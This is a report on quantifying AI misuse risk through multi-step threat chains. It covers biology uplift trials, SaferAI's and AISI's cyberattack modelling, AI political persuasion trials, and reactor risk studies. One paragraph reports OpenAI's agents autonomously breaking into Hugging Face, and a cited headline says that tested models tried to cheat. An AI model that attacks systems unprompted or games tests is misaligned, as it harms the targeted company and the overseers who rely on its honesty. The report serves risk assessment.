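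However, tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity shouldn't rely on attackers being inexperienced. The trial gives this some support. Growing cells was thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group taught themselves within eight weeks. But far fewer completed the harder tasks, even in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory.

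### Models of late 2026

The trial tested mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence about the models people can use now. As with the developer trials, newer models came out before the results did. Hong and colleagues accept this and warn against using their result to estimate the worst case.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues makes the objection more specific. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. Both changes should help novices in particular. Scores on written tests have also risen. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models, working alone, score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about as well as teams of leading virologists.

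But the 2025 trial is a reason not to infer too much from written scores. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks based on figures from published papers may miss this ambiguity. OpenAI's newer benchmark tests how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. This is one of the skills that novices lacked, though a novice would still need to produce the data.

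Working scientists seem to have the same experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

AI may also take over more of the laboratory work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow one of OpenAI's newest models could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. If machines did the physical work, an attacker would depend less on manual skill and more on access to an automated laboratory. But a simulation can't show how well the model would deal with real cells and faulty equipment.

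A laboratory trial with 2026 models would be the best way to settle this, but nobody seems to have published one. It would need many more participants than the first trial, or tasks that more novices can finish.

### How developers acted on the evidence

In 2025, before results from any large laboratory trial were available, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Hindustan Times reports that results on written tests influenced such decisions. Anthropic had also tested whether its models helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues say that these tests showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3.

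If a company must rule out serious help from AI, a trial that finds no effect is sufficient only if it is precise enough to exclude an effect that would matter. Hong and colleagues' main result is consistent with AI multiplying the completion rate by 2.6, so it shouldn't reassure a company that considers a doubling dangerous. A company that worries only about a tenfold increase could take some comfort from it, at least for the models of mid-2025.

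Under this standard, companies may never relax their safeguards, because they must first complete a precise trial of the current model, and a newer model usually arrives before they do. I think that is acceptable when the possible harm is an epidemic, but it means companies will continue to base most decisions on written tests, even though the one large laboratory trial suggests these tests exaggerate how much novices gain.

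When companies can't rule out the danger, they rely on safeguards, which have to work in practice. In the written study, about 90% of participants with AI gave no indication that they had trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Some may never have triggered a refusal, so the figure doesn't show that nine in ten defeated the safeguards, but it is still a poor sign.

Even a precise trial would not measure the step from laboratory skill to actual harm, for which there are only forecasts so far. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. On the log scale, this is a pass-through of about 0.43. But a fivefold result would also suggest that AI had become much more capable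 in other ways, such as helping trained biologists. The forecasters may have been counting those dangers too, in which case the doubling overstates the risk that novices alone would add.

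## Steps of a cyberattack and the whole attack

Researchers can rehearse a cyberattack much more fully than a biological one, because they can let an AI model attack a copy of a company's network without hurting anyone. To judge the danger, SaferAI, a research organisation, splits attacks into steps, estimates how likely each step is to succeed and combines the estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead puts AI models in a simulated network and counts how many of an attack's 32 steps they complete in sequence.

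SaferAI's estimates, which rest mostly on expert judgement, cover the chain from the number of criminals to the money their victims lose. AISI has measurements, but only for the middle of an attack, on a network that nobody is defending.

### Estimating the steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's general method, which puts into practice the risk modelling that Touzet and colleagues recommend. In its application to cyberattacks, the formula is:

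expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of each step's probability given success at all the earlier steps. The experts estimate each step's probability given success at just the step before. The two probabilities are the same as long as attackers can reach a step only by passing all the earlier ones.

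*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario starts with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. The baseline figures draw on surveys, government reports and security companies' data, mostly from before criminals widely used AI.

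SaferAI next estimates how much a given AI model would help an attacker at each step, using two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them. Experts answer questions of roughly this form: if an attacker uses an AI that can solve this task and all the easier ones, how likely is the attacker to succeed at this step?

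SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to answer these questions for one scenario. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then answered again. With ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates. To avoid repeating this for the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts and supply the estimates.

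A simulation then combines the ranges. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible yearly losses. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, which matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too.

### Ransomware against smaller firms

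The nine human experts worked on a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, lock their files and demand a ransom. SaferAI's baseline for it, without AI, is:

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Calculated from the steps |
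| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The ransom figure allows for the roughly 70% of victims who don't pay. Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is the product of the estimated chances of success at nine steps, many of which look easy for the attacker. SaferAI gives four of the later steps chances of 65% to 90%, which multiply to 42%, so the other five must multiply to about 15%. If each of the nine estimates were a tenth too high, for example 66% instead of 60%, the product would be 2.4 times too high. We can't count on such errors cancelling out, because the same people made all the estimates from similar sources.

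The $102 million is also lower than the average that the ranges imply. There could be 30 more groups than the most likely number but only nine fewer, so the average number is above ten. A common rule for such lopsided ranges, and one that SaferAI builds into its simulation, is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If we treat the percentiles in the table as the lowest and highest possible values, the average number of groups is 13.5. If we do the same for attempts and damage and leave the 6.4% unchanged, the total rises to about $180 million.

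In two of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 reduced expected damage. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. Another is that they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if the typical attack is just as harmful as before.

In the ransomware scenario, both the human and the simulated experts expected AI to increase the damage, but the humans predicted much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups disagreed mainly about quantities such as the number of attackers and the cost of an attack, where the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Their probabilities for the steps of the attack were within 6% of each other on average.

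### Which parts are measurements

| Part of the estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Measured by running AI models on the tasks |
| Ransoms and recovery costs | Surveys and payment records, which often conflict |
| Number of groups and attempts | Judgement based on partial records |
| Success at each step without AI | SaferAI's judgement, reviewed by one expert |
| Effect of a benchmark score on each factor | Judged by nine experts in one scenario and by a language model in the other eight |

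The benchmark scores are the only measurements of AI here, and the last row, which connects them to real attacks, is based entirely on judgement. The connection is weak for some factors. For example, neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so Murray and colleagues used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could lock a victim's files. They would prefer uplift trials where those are feasible.

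Cybench is also no longer hard enough to measure further improvement. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of Cybench's tasks. A better model would get the same score, and so the same estimate for every factor tied to the benchmark.

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with a recorded total. Their figures imply that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all the roughly 3,000 people they think work in this trade earned as much per head as the members of such a group, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million.

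That is reassuring about the product of the factors but not about each factor, because twice as many attempts with half the chance of success would give the same total. The check also covers only the ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the damage in this scenario. The rest is recovery cost, and that figure may be too high because it comes from a survey of firms about their most significant attack.

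Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers for decisions yet. They publish them partly so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. Unlike a phrase such as "significantly higher risk", a number can also turn out to be wrong. In their example, a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage, but yearly losses then stay the same. They say there is still too little data on harm caused by AI to validate such models properly.

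### Running the sequence

AISI's simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In each attempt, a model can use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview:

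| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts per version, these rates are imprecise. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would have at least three more successes than the older one in about one in eight comparisons. But there is other evidence that the newer version was better. It was the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes it as much stronger.

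Cooling Tower shows a weakness of running the whole sequence. It focuses on industrial control systems, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about how well that version could attack industrial systems. AISI would have learned more by testing the industrial steps separately.

### What an average of 16 steps implies

Opus 4.6 got halfway on average and never finished. To see whether that is surprising, suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that success at one doesn't affect the next, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. If *p* is the chance of passing a step, the average number of steps completed is

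p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

This equals 16 when *p* is about 95.3%. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then 0.953³², or about 22%, so we would expect about two full completions in ten attempts.

AISI's April report gives ten attempts for Opus 4.6. If each attempt had a 22% chance of success, all ten would fail about 9% of the time, so chance alone could explain the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reuses AISI's data but lists only five attempts per model. With the same chance of success, all five would fail about 29% of the time.

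Mythos Preview also finished less often than the calculation predicts. An average of 22 steps implies a 97.6% chance of passing each step and a 46% chance of finishing, but the first version finished three of its ten attempts. If the calculation were right, three or fewer completions would happen about a quarter of the time. For the two models together, it predicts nearly seven completions in 20 attempts, and three or fewer would happen about 5% of the time.

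This is some evidence that the steps aren't equally hard and independent, though the 5% figure is calculated as if the averages were exact. If the calculation's assumptions hold, an average over ten attempts will often be three or four steps away from the true average. If the true average for Opus 4.6 were 12.4, its chance of finishing would be only 11%, and ten failures would not be surprising.

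A few hard steps could explain the results better. Suppose every step is certain except the 12th, which the model passes 40% of the time, and the 23rd, which it passes 15% of the time. The average is then

11 + (0.4 × 11) + (0.4 × 0.15 × 10) = 16

but the model finishes only 6% of the time, and ten attempts would all fail more often than not. The average would be the same as with 32 equal steps, while the chance of finishing would be less than a third as high. It would also change what to expect from the next model. An improvement at those two steps could raise the completion rate from 6% to nearly 100%, even if the model got no better at anything else.

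The token limit is another possible explanation. In the simulation, a model that fails at a step can usually try again, so many attempts may end because the tokens run out. If each step uses about as many tokens, most attempts will stop at around the same point, and almost none will finish even though the average is 16. The 95% would then depend on the size of the token budget rather than the model's reliability. AISI found that the models were still making progress as they approached 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues argue for this reason that evaluators should report results across a range of budgets.

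Knowing where each attempt stopped would help to separate these explanations. If each of the 32 steps had the same 95.3% chance of success, about a quarter of attempts should fail before completing the sixth. If a few hard steps are the cause, attempts should tend to stop at those steps. If the token budget is the cause, attempts should still be making progress when the tokens run out.

### Similar skills, different distances

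AISI has also compared models on separate tasks and on the full attack sequence. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two models that anyone can download. On short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the older Opus 4.5.

Both did worse in the simulated network than those scores suggest. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and got only about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5.

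This is a problem for any method that infers success in an attack from scores on separate tasks, as SaferAI's does with Cybench and BountyBench. SaferAI's experts could allow for it by lowering their estimates for the later steps, but they would need to know by how much, and the gap differs between models.

AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has many short tasks but few simulated networks. It also did not tune its setup for the downloadable models, so both models could probably have done slightly better. And AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Work on that step would fix only the first problem.

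### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated attack begins after someone has broken in. SaferAI's ransomware scenario includes the break-in, which is one reason not to compare its 6.4% with the 60% that Mythos Preview achieved. The simulation also ends when the model controls the network, so it includes no ransom demand or financial loss.

AISI built the network with weaknesses that form a complete route from the start of the attack to the end, which a real network may not have. The simulation also has no active defenders, no security software that responds to attacks, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access, but that nobody yet knows how it would perform against a well-defended one.

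Even weak defenders could greatly reduce the completion rate. Suppose they had a 1% chance of spotting and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack would escape detection 72% of the time, and a completion rate of 60% would fall to about 43%. With a 5% chance per step, the completion rate would fall to about 12%. Real defenders would also make retries riskier, because each failed try might raise an alarm. AISI says it is working on simulations with monitoring and real-time response.

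SaferAI's step estimates account for ordinary defences. For example, they reflect how often small firms keep usable backups. But they leave out how defenders might respond to AI-assisted attacks, including by using AI themselves.

The two approaches could be combined. The product rule doesn't require a separate number for every step, so a completion rate from a realistic simulation could replace all the estimates between the break-in and the takeover. If attackers get in 30% of the time and then succeed in 20% of simulated attacks against good defences, their overall chance is 6%. This calculation uses two numbers instead of nine, and the completion rate already reflects any dependence between the steps the simulation covers. However, the simulated network would have to resemble the networks that attackers can break into, which are probably worse defended than average.

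AISI's results may matter even more for the number of attempts. SaferAI's baseline assumes about five days of human work per attempt, which costs roughly $600 at its guide salary of $30,000 a year. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. That is not the cost of a successful attack, because Opus 4.6 never finished, and a real attacker would have other costs. But a group of ten people can run many copies of a model at once, so their working hours may no longer limit how often they attack. In the simulated experts' estimates, the number of attempts per attacker was not the biggest source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The experts cited limited infrastructure and the risk of attracting the police, which AISI's simulation does not test.

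### A real attack outside the scenarios

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in what The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* calls an autonomous cyberattack. The break-in confirmed that AI agents can carry out a sequence of steps against a real company. But no malicious human directed it, and all nine of SaferAI's scenarios start with people who intend harm. An estimate based on those scenarios would have missed this attack even if every number in it had been right.

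## From persuasive conversations to changed votes

Researchers can let an AI attack a copy of a company's network, but they can't hold a copy of an election. To judge whether persuasive AI could change who wins, they have to test parts of a longer chain:

1. Someone who wants to sway the election gets an AI in front of voters.
2. Some of those voters talk to it.
3. The conversation changes their attitudes.
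4. The change lasts until election day.
5. They vote differently as a result.
6. Enough of them do so to change who wins.

Large randomised trials show that AI can change attitudes in a few minutes of text chat. Researchers know much less about whether people then vote differently, and older experiments on real campaigns suggest that few do.

### Changing attitudes in a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

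Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points on average. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. Giving the models personal information about the people they talked to added only 0.43 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, measured candidate preference, which is closer to a vote. Around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates. The conversations shifted people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. However, the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect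 in an ordinary campaign is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025).

By 2026, AI was also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Most of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still shifted opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

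The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A spoken conversation leaves room for fewer claims, so the AI's advantage may be smaller there.

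These results are average movements on a 100-point scale, so a 10-point shift could come from supporters growing keener and opponents becoming a little less opposed, without anyone changing sides. Many people did change sides, though. Among those who had opposed the position they were assigned, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

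### How much of the change lasts

Several teams questioned their participants again later. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, for example, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked people about immigration policy again five weeks after a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
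| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | About 38% or 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Five to ten months | 14% |

The two figures for Chen and colleagues come from the same conversations. On an average of three five-point questions, 57% of the effect remained. But the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants rose by about 13 percentage points at first, and only about 5 points of that increase remained later.

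In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points. A campaign could try to maintain the effect by talking to the same voters repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether this works.

### Do the most persuasive treatments change behaviour most?

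The team that tested the debaters also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

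The AI was thus more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is much better established. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. A charity would still have the first donation, but a political campaign needs a change of mind to last until election day.

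The donation experiment shows that AI can change what people do. To test whether attitude change predicts behaviour, researchers have to try several treatments and measure both attitudes and behaviour in the same people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials that did this with 14,779 people in the UK. After a conversation about a cause such as electoral reform or animal welfare, participants rated their support for a real petition and could sign it with their name and email address.

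AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second. But the treatments that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first trial, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

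These correlations are imprecise because there were so few treatments. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The results for one strategy, prompting models to give facts about the issue, are more informative. In the first trial, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard units, against 0.07 for other prompts, yet signing rose about equally under both. In the second trial, it was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

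One possible reason, based on exploratory analyses, is that attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. Those supporters could sign without changing their minds.

This is a problem for the chain at the start of this section, in which people act differently *because* their attitudes have changed. An AI could also win votes by getting a candidate's existing supporters to turn out. A trial that measured only attitudes would miss that effect, and might identify the wrong model or prompt as the most dangerous.

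Attitude results are of some use as a guide to behaviour. AI beat professional canvassers both at changing opinions and at raising money, although the researchers used a different prompt for each task. The choice of strategy may matter less for behaviour than for attitudes. Consistent with this, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports no significant overall difference in donations between chatbots that expressed different personalities.

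Signing a petition right after a conversation is much easier than voting on a fixed day weeks later. The trials did not test whether a conversation affects political action after such a delay.

### Getting voters to talk

Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. A voter must *receive* a message before deciding whether to *accept* it. Most persuasion trials test only acceptance, because researchers pay people to take part.

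To test the other step, Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. One advert offered $1 for a conversation, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers also tried an advert without payment and recruitment through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. From these costs and the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks, they estimated that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts.

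AI looks cheaper here because Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would be as persuasive in the real world as in their survey, but that a video advert would keep only 1% of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from a panel of 12 experts, and the median was 14%. At 14%, video costs about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. That reduction may be too large, since someone who chooses to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advert to end. But even without any reduction, the chatbot would cost several times as much as video at $7.

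The "persuaded voters" in this calculation had also changed their minds about college tuition, which needn't change how they vote.

Newer models are more persuasive than the ones Chen and colleagues used. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven recent models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign adverts did, whereas Chen and colleagues found their models about as persuasive as adverts. Whoever uses these models still has to get people to listen. A company that already runs a popular chatbot would have a large advantage, because hundreds of millions of people talk to such chatbots every week.

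### An invented campaign

Suppose a campaign targets one million people and 5% of them talk to its AI. Among those who do, support for its candidate rises by 3 percentage points, and half of that gain lasts until election day. These numbers are invented, but they show how the links combine:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 750 changed votes

If all 750 people would otherwise have voted for the main rival, the margin between the two candidates changes by 1,500. That could decide a very close local race but would not change the result of most national ones.

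Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input | Value in the example | Possible range | Changed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who talk to the AI | 5% | 0.9% to 50% | 135 to 7,500 |
| Rise in support | 3 points | 1 to 10 points | 250 to 2,500 |
| Share of the rise that lasts | 50% | 14% to 57% | 210 to 855 |

The 0.9% comes from the paid Meta advert, and the range for how much lasts comes from the follow-up surveys. The 50% is a guess at what a company might achieve by building persuasion into a chatbot that people already use, and the range for the rise in support is also a guess.

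Because the inputs are multiplied, the uncertainty each one adds depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of its range. Engagement varies by a factor of 56, the rise in support by a factor of 10 and the share that lasts by a factor of about 4. If the inputs vary independently and the ranges are equally cautious, engagement accounts for about 70% of the variance on a log scale. Ben Tappin makes a similar argument about digital media in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

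The example also assumes that everyone whose new preference lasts will vote according to it. If almost none of them do, the result is close to zero, however many people talk to the AI.

### What happened when real campaigns contacted voters

A share close to zero is plausible. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments in which US campaigns tried to persuade voters through mail, phone calls, adverts and visits. In the earlier experiments they collected, contact within two months of a general election raised a candidate's vote share by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. If the AI in the example did no better, its 50,000 conversations would change about 65 votes, or 275 at the top of the interval.

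Kalla and Broockman argue that voters near a general election have already heard what they care to know, and that most of them choose by party label. Contacting voters more than two months before the election did seem to work when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had disappeared by the time of later surveys. The average immediate gain was 2.1 points, though the interval just includes zero.

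Nine of the experiments were Kalla and Broockman's studies of doorstep conversations, in which canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then made a case about that issue. The average effect was still zero. Voters who never opened the door can't explain this result, because the researchers estimated the effect on people the campaigns reached, where possible. Personalisation also added very little in the AI trials. These findings weaken the objection that a leaflet is nothing like a long, personalised AI conversation that costs a few cents to run.

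The reply is stronger if it is based on the amount of information AI provides, which no canvasser can match. Lin and colleagues found that AI changed candidate preferences even in the run-up to a presidential election, when Kalla and Broockman's theory predicts almost no effect. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 trials, told Scientific American that the findings are evidence against the view that changing people's minds about politics is extremely difficult. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the AI and how much from testing people who had agreed to a conversation and answered questions immediately afterwards.

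AI may have more influence where voters have no party label to rely on. In votes on ballot measures, campaign contact raised support by 3.2 points on average (interval 1.4 to 5.0). Most AI persuasion trials use policy questions, which are more like ballot measures than like a presidential election.

AI could also help campaigns find the few voters they can persuade. The organisation that ran Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments used early results to choose whom to visit later. Kalla and Broockman report in a summary of their work that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting did. A campaign that can run thousands of cheap conversations could do such experiments more often.

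Researchers could test the effect on votes directly by offering AI conversations in randomly chosen voting districts and comparing the official results. Some of the older experiments did this with ordinary campaign contact and found an average effect of −0.02 points. But the invented campaign would raise its candidate's share by only 0.075 points among the people it targets, even if all of them voted. The interval around Kalla and Broockman's estimate of 0.13 points extends 0.42 points either way, so a trial as precise as all those experiments combined would probably miss an effect of 750 votes. Researchers would need at least 30 times as much data, and collecting it would risk changing the result of a real election.

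## Reactor accidents: a chain estimate checked against events

Nobody has yet been able to compare an estimate for an AI threat chain with the harm at its end, but nuclear engineers have been able to check an estimate against actual accidents. In 1975 they published an estimate of how often the core of a US power reactor would melt, when no reactor of the type they studied had ever had a meltdown. Meltdowns followed at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. The estimate was probably several times too low and its range too narrow, but the engineers had correctly identified the kind of accident that happened first.

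### How the study worked

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, at first about 7% as much as before. If all cooling fails, the core melts. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts about a worse accident, in which the building around the reactor failed too. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

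The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, replaced the poll with a calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator that year, published it. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a team of about 60 people for three years. US reactors of this type had by then run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. But that record could rule out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so the team had to build its estimate from the parts.

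It used event trees, which start with something going wrong and branch at each safety system that might stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its normal cooling water once in 20 years. The backup pumps that should then supply water fail 1% of the time. If they fail, an emergency system can inject water into the reactor, but it fails 2% of the time. Whichever system supplies the water, the plant also needs a system to carry heat away over the following weeks, which fails 0.1% of the time.

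| Backup pumps | Emergency injection | Long-term heat removal | Core | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Works | Safe | 98.9% |
| Work | Not needed | Fails | Melts | 0.099% |
| Fail | Works | Works | Safe | 0.98% |
| Fail | Works | Fails | Melts | 0.001% |
| Fail | Fails | Too late to help | Melts | 0.02% |

Each probability is a product of the kind described at the start of this report. To get the overall risk, analysts add the probabilities of the paths that damage the core, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains. Here they total 0.12%, so with one such event every 20 years, the core melts about once in 17,000 years. Five-sixths of that risk comes from failures of long-term heat removal, which is the most reliable of the three systems but has no backup.

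The 1% for the backup pumps comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose there are two pumps and either is enough. If each independently fails 5% of the time, both fail 0.25% of the time. The system also fails if a maintenance crew has left a valve closed (0.5%) or if the controls don't start the pumps (0.25%). Together these causes give about 1%.

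Rasmussen's team took failure rates from reactor records where it could, and otherwise from records of similar equipment elsewhere or the judgement of experienced engineers. It analysed two plants in detail, one of each main US design, and applied the results to the 100 reactors expected by about 1980.

The estimate was about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year that one of the 100 reactors would melt down. The NRC put the uncertainty at a factor of five either way, giving a range from one per 4,000 to one per 100,000 reactor-years.

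### The Lewis review

After critics attacked the study, the NRC asked seven experts in 1977 to review it, some of them earlier critics and some earlier defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error, a factor of five, was too small.

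Part of the problem was that some of the study's probability distributions rested on only a few data points, and the team had added no uncertainty for generalizing from two reactors to 100.

Lewis and colleagues also objected to how the study treated common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts at once. For example, the team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one in a hundred single-rod failures has a cause that also disables the other two, the probability is one in a million. The team had no data to choose between these two probabilities, so it multiplied them together and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

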